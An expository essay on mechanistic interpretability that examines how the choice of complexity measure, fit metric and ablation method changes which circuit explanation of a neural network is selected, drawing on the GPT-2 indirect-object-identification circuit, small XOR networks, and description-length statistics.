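# How the choice of complexity measure changes which mechanistic explanation is selected

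## What is being chosen when a mechanistic explanation is chosen?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Programmers write the procedure that trains the network, but not the computation it ends up performing, so researchers have to reconstruct that computation from the numbers inside the network. They aim to produce a mechanistic explanation, which consists of an algorithm and a mapping that assigns each of its steps to a place in the network.

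The evidence is often consistent with more than one mechanistic explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that both looked valid. When several explanations fit the evidence, researchers usually choose the simplest. But simplicity can mean few parts, a short description or a quick proof that the explanation is right, and the simplest explanation by one of these measures may not be the simplest by another.

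### Networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network is one long arithmetic expression that can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are components. The smallest common component is the neuron, which multiplies each number arriving from other neurons by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the answer on. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the edges of the graph are the weighted connections between neurons. Training sets the weights. The activations are the numbers that flow through the graph for a particular input.

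Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how every component reads from this stream and adds its output back to it. Attention heads mostly carry information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of ordinary neurons, mostly transform information at a single position or retrieve stored facts. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.

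The best-studied example of a mechanistic explanation concerns GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that, by their account, produces it. Their circuit has 26 attention heads.

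Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual output as a kind of constant, so Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the averages kept the information that a name was due but not which name had occurred twice. A third method, resample ablation, replaces the output with the activation from a different input.

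With the heads outside the circuit ablated, how much of the behaviour survives? The full model's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 3.56 on average. The circuit alone falls 0.46 short of that, so it recovers 87%. This is a measurement of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does, including under interventions. Many later papers rescale the score so that 0 stands for the fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this form, with m for performance on the task:

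faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

The researcher decides what counts as one component. Wang and colleagues treated a whole attention head, with its four weight matrices, as a unit. They left the MLPs running throughout, so the 26 components include no MLPs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) treated single neurons and single channels of the residual stream as nodes, and counted every nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. In a model they trained to have very few nonzero weights, the circuit that closes a quoted string with the matching quotation mark has 9 edges and 12 nodes, which are a different kind of unit from the 26 heads.

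### An algorithm and a mapping

Wang and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, without which the list of heads would not explain anything. The algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. They then assigned the steps to groups of heads. "Duplicate token heads" detect the repeated name, "S-inhibition heads" steer later attention away from it, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the algorithm in such an explanation the "what" and the heads the "where".

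The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two networks, constructed here as an example that can be checked by hand, compute it with two neurons each. A neuron outputs 0 whenever its formula gives a negative value. The first network has neurons h₁ = A + B and h₂ = A + B − 1, and outputs h₁ − 2h₂. The second has neurons g₁ = A − B and g₂ = B − A, and outputs g₁ + g₂.

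| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | g₁ | g₂ | g₁ + g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first network, a good explanation is the formula "(A or B) and not (A and B)". The mapping assigns "A or B" to h₁ and "A and B" to h₂, and each is true whenever its neuron is above 0. For the second network, the natural formula is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", with one neuron for each bracket.

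Méloux and colleagues require such a mapping to be consistent, meaning that running the network one step and then translating the activations must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. In a harder test, we intervene on the network's activations. For example, we run the first network on A = 0, B = 1, but replace the value of h₂ with 1, its value from the run on A = 1, B = 1. The formula now gives "true and not true", which is false. The network's output drops from 1 to −1, which also counts as false with a threshold of one half, so the explanation passes. This test requires a mapping, which is why *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats whether a network implements an algorithm as always relative to an alignment between the two.

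One might measure the complexity of three objects: the input-output function, the algorithm and the mapping. Measuring the function's complexity doesn't help us choose between explanations, because both formulas compute XOR and so get the same number under any given measure. There are other candidates too. Méloux and colleagues enumerated 56 distinct formulas for XOR that use only "and", "or" and "not" and nest them at most three deep.

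The algorithms differ in complexity, but the size of the difference depends on the description language, which consists of the basic terms and the code for writing them down. With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations, the first formula needs four operations and the second needs five. If "and not" is added as a single operation, each needs three and the difference disappears. The mapping also has its own complexity. In the example it is trivial, with one neuron and one threshold per variable, but the definition also allows a mapping that spreads a variable over hundreds of neurons and decodes it with an elaborate rule.

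### The selection rule

Faithfulness alone would select an explanation that nobody wants. Any circuit is an interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks, and not a very useful one; by the same logic the complete network is a perfectly faithful account of the complete network. Researchers therefore penalise complexity, and nearly all of them use some version of one rule: choose the explanation with the lowest value of

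misfit + λ × complexity,

where λ (lambda) is a weight that fixes how much extra misfit one will accept to save one unit of complexity.

The rule is older than most work on circuits. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used it for LIME, a method that explains single predictions of any classifier by fitting a simple model around them. The paper left both terms open, so complexity might be the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) minimises the divergence between the intact model's output probabilities and the ablated model's, plus λ times the average degree to which components stay switched on. Without the second term, the paper notes, the procedure would keep the entire model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit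 Discovery* (2025) multiplies the misfit by 1 − λ and the count of nodes by λ. Gao and colleagues instead look for the smallest circuit whose loss on the task is at most 0.15, so the trade-off between fit and size is set by this target rather than by a weight.

Whoever applies the rule has three things to choose: the measure of fit, the measure of complexity and λ.

Even the measure of fit, which seems the most neutral choice, can change which explanation is selected. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head IOI circuit with a smaller one that lacked, among other heads, the "backup name movers", which take over the copying only when the regular name movers are ablated. The smaller circuit was at least as faithful, with a gap of 0.1 to the full model against 0.46 for the larger circuit, so size and faithfulness together would have favoured it. Wang and colleagues kept the larger circuit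 because they also wanted completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same heads are knocked out of both, and the smaller circuit failed that test more easily.

Even faithfulness can be measured in different ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit using other reasonable procedures. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, to a median well above 100% in one version, which means that the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered it. They also examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection is included in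 the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection is left out. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one specifies the ablation. They suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation for one who wants to know only how the model finds the right name.

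Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three families of complexity measure: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These may rank explanations differently. Gao and colleagues use the number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability, but they call circuit size only a proxy for it. To check that a person could follow the circuits, they spent about a day of a researcher's work on each of three.

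An example with invented numbers shows how the selected explanation depends on both the weight λ and the complexity measure. Explanation P has a misfit of 0.10 and 5 nodes, and explanation Q has a misfit of 0.02 and 9 nodes. Each explanation's score is its misfit plus λ times its number of nodes, and the lower score wins. At λ = 0.01, P scores 0.15 and Q scores 0.11, so Q wins. At λ = 0.03, P scores 0.25 and Q scores 0.29, so P wins. The scores are equal at λ = 0.02. If complexity is measured by edges instead, and P's nodes are densely connected with 10 edges while Q's form a chain with 8, then Q has both the better fit and the lower complexity, so it wins at every positive λ.

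### Bits and codes

Nodes and edges are easy to count but hard to compare with each other, and harder still to compare with thresholds and formulas. Description length measures them all in bits, or binary digits. There are 2ⁿ codewords of n bits, so naming one of N things takes log₂ N bits, rounded up if the digits have to be whole. Naming one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes about 7.2 bits. Naming 26 of them one after another takes about 186 bits, but the order of the list carries no information, and a code for unordered sets needs only about 95.

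Codewords can have different lengths. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example of three symbols with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a string like 01011 can be split into codewords in only one way, even without commas. The lengths 1, 2 and 2 suit symbols that occur with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. In general, an event of probability p has a code length of −log₂ p bits. A near-certain event (p = 0.99) takes about a hundredth of a bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten bits. For N equally likely things, p is 1/N, and the rule gives log₂ N again.

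Short codewords are scarce. At most two things can have a one-bit name and at most four a two-bit name. In general, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords of a prefix code cannot exceed 1 (the Kraft inequality). These terms can therefore be treated as probabilities, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this to interpret a complexity measure as a prior, a distribution of belief before seeing any data. An explanation ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. The misfit can also be measured in bits, because if an explanation gives probability p to what the network did, specifying that behavior takes another −log₂ p bits. With both terms in the same unit, λ = 1 becomes a natural choice. This is the idea behind minimum description length (MDL), one of several statistical methods for setting the penalty, along with the Akaike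 and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC).

Measuring complexity in bits still leaves the researcher free to choose the code, however. The tutorial points out that once the data are in, one can always design a code that writes them as "1". Likewise, anyone who chooses the code after seeing the candidate explanations can give a favourite a description just one bit long.

### When a selection counts as objective

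*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a sense in which selecting an explanation could be objective despite this freedom. In its framework, the researcher declares which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure errors. Preferences for simplicity enter as limits on the admissible explanations or as a prior over them. After that, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem", because the answer is a property of the network and the task. The paper acknowledges that no such declaration is correct apart from a purpose, and that a researcher could choose one so that a favoured explanation is selected. It says only that researchers should report the choice.

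Reporting a choice does not justify it, so a somewhat stricter standard is useful. A selection is objective if it follows from the network and a stated aim, whoever does the measuring. The network need not contain one true algorithm, and different aims can lead to different explanations, as with the two questions Miller and colleagues distinguish about the IOI circuit. Agreement alone does not meet this standard. If every laboratory counted nodes because the usual software does, they would all select the same explanation, but only because of the software. The standard is also not met when two teams with the same network and aim select different explanations because one counted heads and the other counted bits, and neither the network nor the aim favours either way of counting.

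## How many explanations fit the same network equally well?

The choice of complexity measure matters mainly when more than one explanation is faithful to the network. When several incompatible explanations meet the accepted criteria, researchers call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics. Méloux and colleagues measured it in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but either describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

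### Every explanation of a small network

Their main example is an MLP that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They examined it in two directions. In the circuit-first direction, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. In the algorithm-first direction, the researcher writes down an algorithm and then looks for neurons that carry out its steps. Each direction can fail to give a unique answer at two points, which makes four questions:

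| Question | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | Consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Does only one algorithm fit? | Tested algorithms with a perfect mapping | 2 of 2 |
| Does an algorithm fit in only one place? | Perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms together | 159 |

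To find circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own, with zeros in place of all other neurons and connections. A circuit that still performs the task under this test is called a sheaf. To interpret a circuit, they went through it layer by layer, picked a threshold that splits each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and listed the logic gates that would turn the neuron's inputs into that pattern.

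Each mapping was tested by copying a group of neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. A mapping is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap. "Minimal" means that when one perfect mapping contains another, only one of them is counted. The circuits have 45,543 interpretations in total, and the mappings add 159 explanations.

Part of the larger number comes from interpretations that agree on every possible input. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network. In several of them, the two first-layer neurons compute "not both" and "neither". A neuron in the next layer can then be interpreted equally well as an OR of those two values or as a copy of the first. These gates differ only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, which no values of A and B produce, and each ambiguity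 of this kind multiplies the number of interpretations.

Interventions can force combinations that never otherwise occur, and far fewer explanations pass this test. The circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations in this second network. The algorithm-first search tried all 56 formulas for XOR on the same network and found 12 mappings, which belong to four formulas.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first direction. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that keep more than 70% of the network. No network had a unique circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had a unique minimal mapping. Training the networks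 to a much lower error reduced the number of fitting algorithms only modestly.

Training a network on several tasks at once made more difference. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the network learned up to four gates in parallel, then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. This is a reason to doubt that the enormous counts carry over to language models, which learn many tasks with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, but that network also had only one task.

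### Ties that simplicity cannot break

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that either criterion should do so, and ask whether an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more node.

The 12 mappings of the second network show that simplicity can rule out some explanations without singling one out. The four formulas form two pairs, and within each pair one formula turns into the other by De Morgan's law, with true and false swapped at the same neurons. Most people would call these the same explanation in different notation, which leaves two algorithms. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". The other computes the same thing and then combines the result with "A or B" again, which changes nothing. The second is longer by any sensible count of operations, so simplicity rules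 it out. But the shorter one still fits in two places, because either of two first-layer neurons can serve as "A or B". Both placements use the same formula and the same number of neurons, so a complexity measure can't choose between them.

Selecting for simplicity can also pick the wrong circuit. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, a widely used search method that goes through a model's connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal changes the output little. They tried it on a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate, and both heads are on. Deleting one head changes nothing because the other keeps the gate on, so ACDC deletes the first head it visits and then has to keep the second. It therefore returns one of two circuits of equal size and faithfulness, depending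 on which head it visits first. The correct circuit contains both heads, but a penalty on size rules it out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and each is sufficient alone. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many models fit the data because they are too limited to rule out the alternatives. Restricting the admissible explanations, for instance to small ones, helps with underspecification. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination. In the OR example, ablating both heads together turns the gate off, which shows that the pair matters.

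### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but a researcher can look for alternatives on purpose. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 small. They started from an existing method, DiscoGP, which can prune both edges and weights. They left the weights alone and gave each of the model's roughly 32,500 edges a switch. Gradient descent adjusts the probability that each switch is on. After a first sheaf R has emerged, they run the search again with an extra penalty on R's edges, so that it minimises

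fidelity loss + λₛ × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λₒ × overlap with R.

The fidelity loss is low when the sheaf performs the task. The sparsity term is the average probability that an edge is on, and the overlap term adds up the same probabilities for the edges in R only. The completeness term pushes the rest of the model towards failing the task.

For the IOI task, this produced one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both always gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance predicts but still small. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On eight further tests of grammar and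 code completion, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91.3% and 100%.

The two IOI sheaves look much more alike when compared by their nodes, 64.2% of which are shared. But this overlap is weak evidence of a common mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks even when the tasks are unrelated.

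Chen and colleagues then repeated the penalised search until they had 20 IOI sheaves, with an average accuracy of 99.59% and about 929 edges each. Together these cover 7,382 edges, and only 11 edges belong to all 20. They conclude that the sheaves do not converge on a common core. But 20 random selections of this density would have no edges in common, and when Chen and colleagues reduced the shared part to 11 edges, it still solved more than 90% of the examples by itself.

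From those 11 edges they extracted a sheaf with only three, which reaches 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and from that head to the output. Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none of them is indispensable.

Cutting any two of the three edges, though, lowers accuracy to about 31%, and a search barred from using any of them finds no good sheaf for IOI as a whole. When the task is split by the order of the names, each half ("Mary and John ... John gave" and "John and Mary ... John gave") has sparse, accurate sheaves that avoid all three edges. The model may therefore handle IOI as two tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found similar splits elsewhere. Of 136 pairs of variants of the same task, only 43 had circuits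 that each worked on the other variant.

How many explanations fit also depends on how fit is measured. Testing only whether a circuit prefers the right name is lenient, since it ignores the rest of the output. Using another mask-learning method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared a loss based only on the task with one based on the model's whole output distribution. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4% with the task-only loss and 34.0% with the full-distribution loss. Some of the rival explanations therefore fit only because the criterion is lenient.

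### What the existence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that circuits with little overlap must exist. It treats the model's output scores as a sum to which each edge adds a fixed amount. Suppose we round these sums to a grid of spacing δ. Circuits with s edges, each contributing at most B to any score, can then fall into at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells, where D is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must share a cell, and their scores differ by at most δ. If the cells are crowded enough, some pair in the same cell also has few edges in common. And if the model's preferred answer leads by more than twice the error in the scores, the error cannot change the answer.

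The additive picture leaves out normalisation layers and holds only approximately, since cutting one edge changes what later components receive. A more serious gap is that sharing a cell only makes two circuits close to each other, so both could be wrong in the same way. The theorem separately assumes that pruned circuits' scores stay close to the full model's, although this faithfulness is the result one would most want it to prove.

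The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof has one edge per head and one per MLP, which for GPT-2 small gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges and about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. If each score has ten distinguishable values, 47 prompts with one score each give as many possible combinations of scores as there are circuits. With more prompts, the proof no longer guarantees that different circuits get the same scores, though such circuits may still exist. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

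### Finding a computation or building one

Setting 32,500 switches by gradient descent is a kind of training, so the search might build a working IOI procedure from parts that the intact model uses for something else. The 20 sheaves would then be 20 new networks made out of GPT-2's weights. *Break It Down* (2023) raises this concern about learned masks because earlier work had found surprising abilities in masks trained on randomly initialised networks. The obvious control is to run the same search on a model that never learned the task.

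Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, ran such a control on BERT, an older language model. They learned masks for three linguistic tasks, first on the trained model, then after resetting its main layers to random values, and finally after resetting its word representations as well. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Trained model | Main layers reset | Everything reset |
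|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Recognising names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

The large gaps for parsing and names suggest that the masks mostly pick up something the model had learned. The weights the masks kept also clustered in particular layers of the trained model but spread evenly over the layers of the reset one. Still, a score of 71.53% on random weights is substantial. Part of it comes from a small classifier that Cao and colleagues trained together with each mask. Chen and colleagues used no such classifier.

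Conmy and colleagues ran a test closer to the GPT-2 searches, using a two-layer transformer. The task was induction, in which the model continues a sequence seen earlier in the text. They scrambled the model's weights, which destroyed the behaviour, and tested whether each search method could still reproduce the original model's outputs. All methods did much better on the trained network. But learned masks combined with zero ablation also made progress on the scrambled one, which the researchers took as a sign that such methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist. The same combination produced the sheaves in GPT-2, for which Chen and colleagues report no control on an untrained or scrambled model.

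A common but weaker control compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size, as in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). This rules out chance as the reason the circuit performs well, but it doesn't show whether optimising a mask recovered the model's computation or created a different one, because the optimised mask should beat random masks in either case.

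The three-edge sheaf gives some reason to take the objection seriously. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. The sheaf supplies head 7 with values only. Without any signal in its queries and keys, the head attends evenly to the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a "negative name mover", which lowers the score of the names it attends to. With even attention, it would lower the repeated name's score more than that of the indirect object, which occurs only once, so the indirect object would come out ahead. If this inference is right, the sheaf solves IOI by counting how often each name occurs, whereas the heads in the original account solve it by attending to the right name.

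Ablation can distort the comparison even between circuits that nobody optimised. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the components inside a circuit receive unusual inputs when ablation changes everything around them. They made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping parts in and out of published ones, then checked whether the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts also had the higher faithfulness score. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and in 53.4% under zero ablation. Their standard for "better" relies on resample ablation, so the comparison somewhat favours that method. In a separate test, though, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings.

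Some of the multiplicity arises without learned masks. ACDC uses none, yet Chen and colleagues got different IOI circuits from it by changing the order in which it visits the heads of a layer, as the OR gate example suggests. Under resample ablation, 174 of 608 edges (29%) appeared in every run. The corresponding share was below 1% for the 20 DiscoGP sheaves and about 5% or 29% for Edge Pruning, depending on the loss. The small XOR networks involve no optimised masks either. Méloux and colleagues even found several explanations in untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance. These explanations are not necessarily false, since the networks do compute the gate, but training cannot have favoured any one of them.

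This is good evidence that several circuits exist for one behaviour, but the claim that a language model contains 20 nearly separate mechanisms for IOI will not be well supported until someone runs the same search on a scrambled GPT-2.

### Backup components

Researchers already knew that networks contain redundant components, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Later work described a broader "hydra effect", in which other layers compensate for an ablated one. In such cases the intact model can still have a unique explanation, and the backup components belong to a second explanation that covers the model's behavior after ablation.

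Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backups because they are all present and active during normal operation. Their figures support the claim that the sheaves are not backups better than the claim that they are all active. Removing the first IOI sheaf leaves most of the model in place, including 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the level of guessing. A backup would have kept accuracy up, but so should the second sheaf if it were doing the task independently in the intact model. Either it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first sheaf, or it works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The first explanation is likely, given how much the few edges common to all sheaves can do alone.

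A larger model provides better evidence of simultaneous activity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which, as the model reasons step by step, several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time. As the title suggests, different circuits may still be one mechanism.

### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Researchers often support an explanation by intervening on a chosen group of neurons and showing that the answer changes. In an example from the AI company Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but without a certain group of 18 neurons it answers "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary. It uses groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, because 12 neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

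Each question had two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz recorded the 12 neurons while the model answered only the first step ("Simba"), then wrote these activations into its run on the full question. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect. A few of the chosen neurons were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

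In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the margin between the logits of the correct and the intermediate answer. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This makes sense, because a small margin takes few neurons to overcome, so a group of 12 can contain two separate sets that each overcome it. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data. Margins also vary between questions, so the question itself may be responsible for the difference.

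These subsets also meet a narrower criterion than the sheaves, because they are only sufficient to change an answer, while a sheaf has to produce the answer alone. Finding no disjoint subsets among 12 preselected neurons also does not rule out disjoint subsets elsewhere in the model.

A second experiment shows that the number of explanations depends on the ablation method. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Depending on the question, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of the 12 neurons produced at least half of the full effect, and each subset counts as an alternative explanation under this test. Yavuz then used resample ablation, replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital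 questions, and the margin barely moved. The neurons have nearly the same activation on every question, so the model depends on their constant output, and they show no sign of carrying information about any particular city. Resample ablation therefore finds no explanation in these neurons for how the model picks Paris over Stockholm, despite the many subsets found with zero ablation.

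## What is a complexity penalty for?

Statisticians penalise complexity because a good fit can be an accident. A curve of degree nine can pass through any ten data points, but it usually predicts the eleventh badly because its bends follow the measurement errors in the first ten. A penalty for each adjustable coefficient reduces this overfitting by favouring a curve with fewer bends, which misses the ten points slightly but usually predicts the next one better.

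Neural networks overfit too, and a penalty can prevent it. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) built a small network by hand that gives the correct probabilities for words in a toy fragment of English. They then used an evolutionary search to modify the network and improve its score on a sample of sentences. With no penalty, only a generous cap on size, the search ended with a network that fitted the sample 4.0% better than the true probabilities do. On a test covering every sentence up to a certain length, its loss was 39.4% above the optimum. When the score also penalized the network's description length in bits, the test loss was 2.0% above the optimum, and the network shrank from 870 bits to 414.

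Circuit researchers use a rule of the same form, misfit plus weighted complexity. But in Abudy and colleagues' search, the source had to be inferred from a limited sample, whereas an interpreter has a complete copy of the source, the network. So the statistician's reasons for a penalty may not apply.

### Prediction, truth and compression

The standard penalties start from the likelihood L, the probability that a statistical model gives to the data once its adjustable parameters have their best-fitting values. The worse the fit, the lower ln L. For a model with k parameters and n data points, the two best-known criteria are

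AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

and in both cases the lowest score wins.

AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. Compared with using a parameter's best long-run value, tuning it to one sample raises ln L on that sample by about half a unit and lowers it by about half a unit on the next sample of the same size. The first sample's ln L therefore overstates how well the tuned model will fit the next sample by about one unit per parameter. To correct for this, AIC subtracts k, the number of parameters, from ln L, then multiplies the result by −2.

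In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this correction to argue that data can bear on what form a curve should take, through Akaike's estimate of predictive accuracy. Philosophers had traditionally held that data cannot show this, so that prior probabilities, background theory or a separate preference for simplicity must decide. On Forster and Sober's view, we should prefer the simpler curve when, and only when, we can expect it to predict better, so we need not defend simplicity as a mark of truth.

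The goal of BIC is to select the model that generated the data. If that model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as data accumulate, a property statisticians call consistency. Intuitively, the penalty of ln n per parameter reflects the information needed to state the parameter's value. With n observations, we can estimate a parameter to within a range whose width is proportional to 1/√n, and stating its value to that precision takes about ½ ln n units of information. BIC doubles both this quantity and ln L, which gives the penalty of ln n.

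The goal of minimum description length (MDL) is compression. Its two-part form counts the bits needed to write down a hypothesis H, called L(H), adds the bits needed to write down the data D with the help of H, called L(D | H), and selects the hypothesis with the smallest total. This doesn't require assuming that any candidate is true. However, the lengths depend on the code chosen for the hypotheses, and the two-part form doesn't determine which one to use.

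Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is a version of MDL that avoids this choice by giving a code to the whole model instead of to each setting of its parameters. It assigns to the data x the probability

P(x) = (best likelihood the model can reach on x) / (sum of the best likelihoods over all possible data).

In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) call the logarithm of the denominator the model's complexity. The denominator is the sum, over all possible data sets, of the highest probability the model can give each one. Suppose the model is a coin with an adjustable probability of heads, tossed twice. Setting that probability to 1 gives two heads probability 1, and setting it to 0 gives two tails probability 1. Each of the two mixed sequences has probability at most ¼, which a fair coin gives it. The sum is 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, so the complexity is log₂ 2.5, or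 about 1.32 bits. A coin with a fixed bias has complexity 0, because its four probabilities add up to 1. Complexity in this sense measures how many different data sets a model could have fitted.

*Theory as data compression* (2026) states that the NML code has the smallest worst-case regret of any code. Regret is the number of bits a code uses beyond what the best-fitting parameter values, chosen in hindsight, would have needed. For the coin, NML's regret is 1.32 bits for every sequence.

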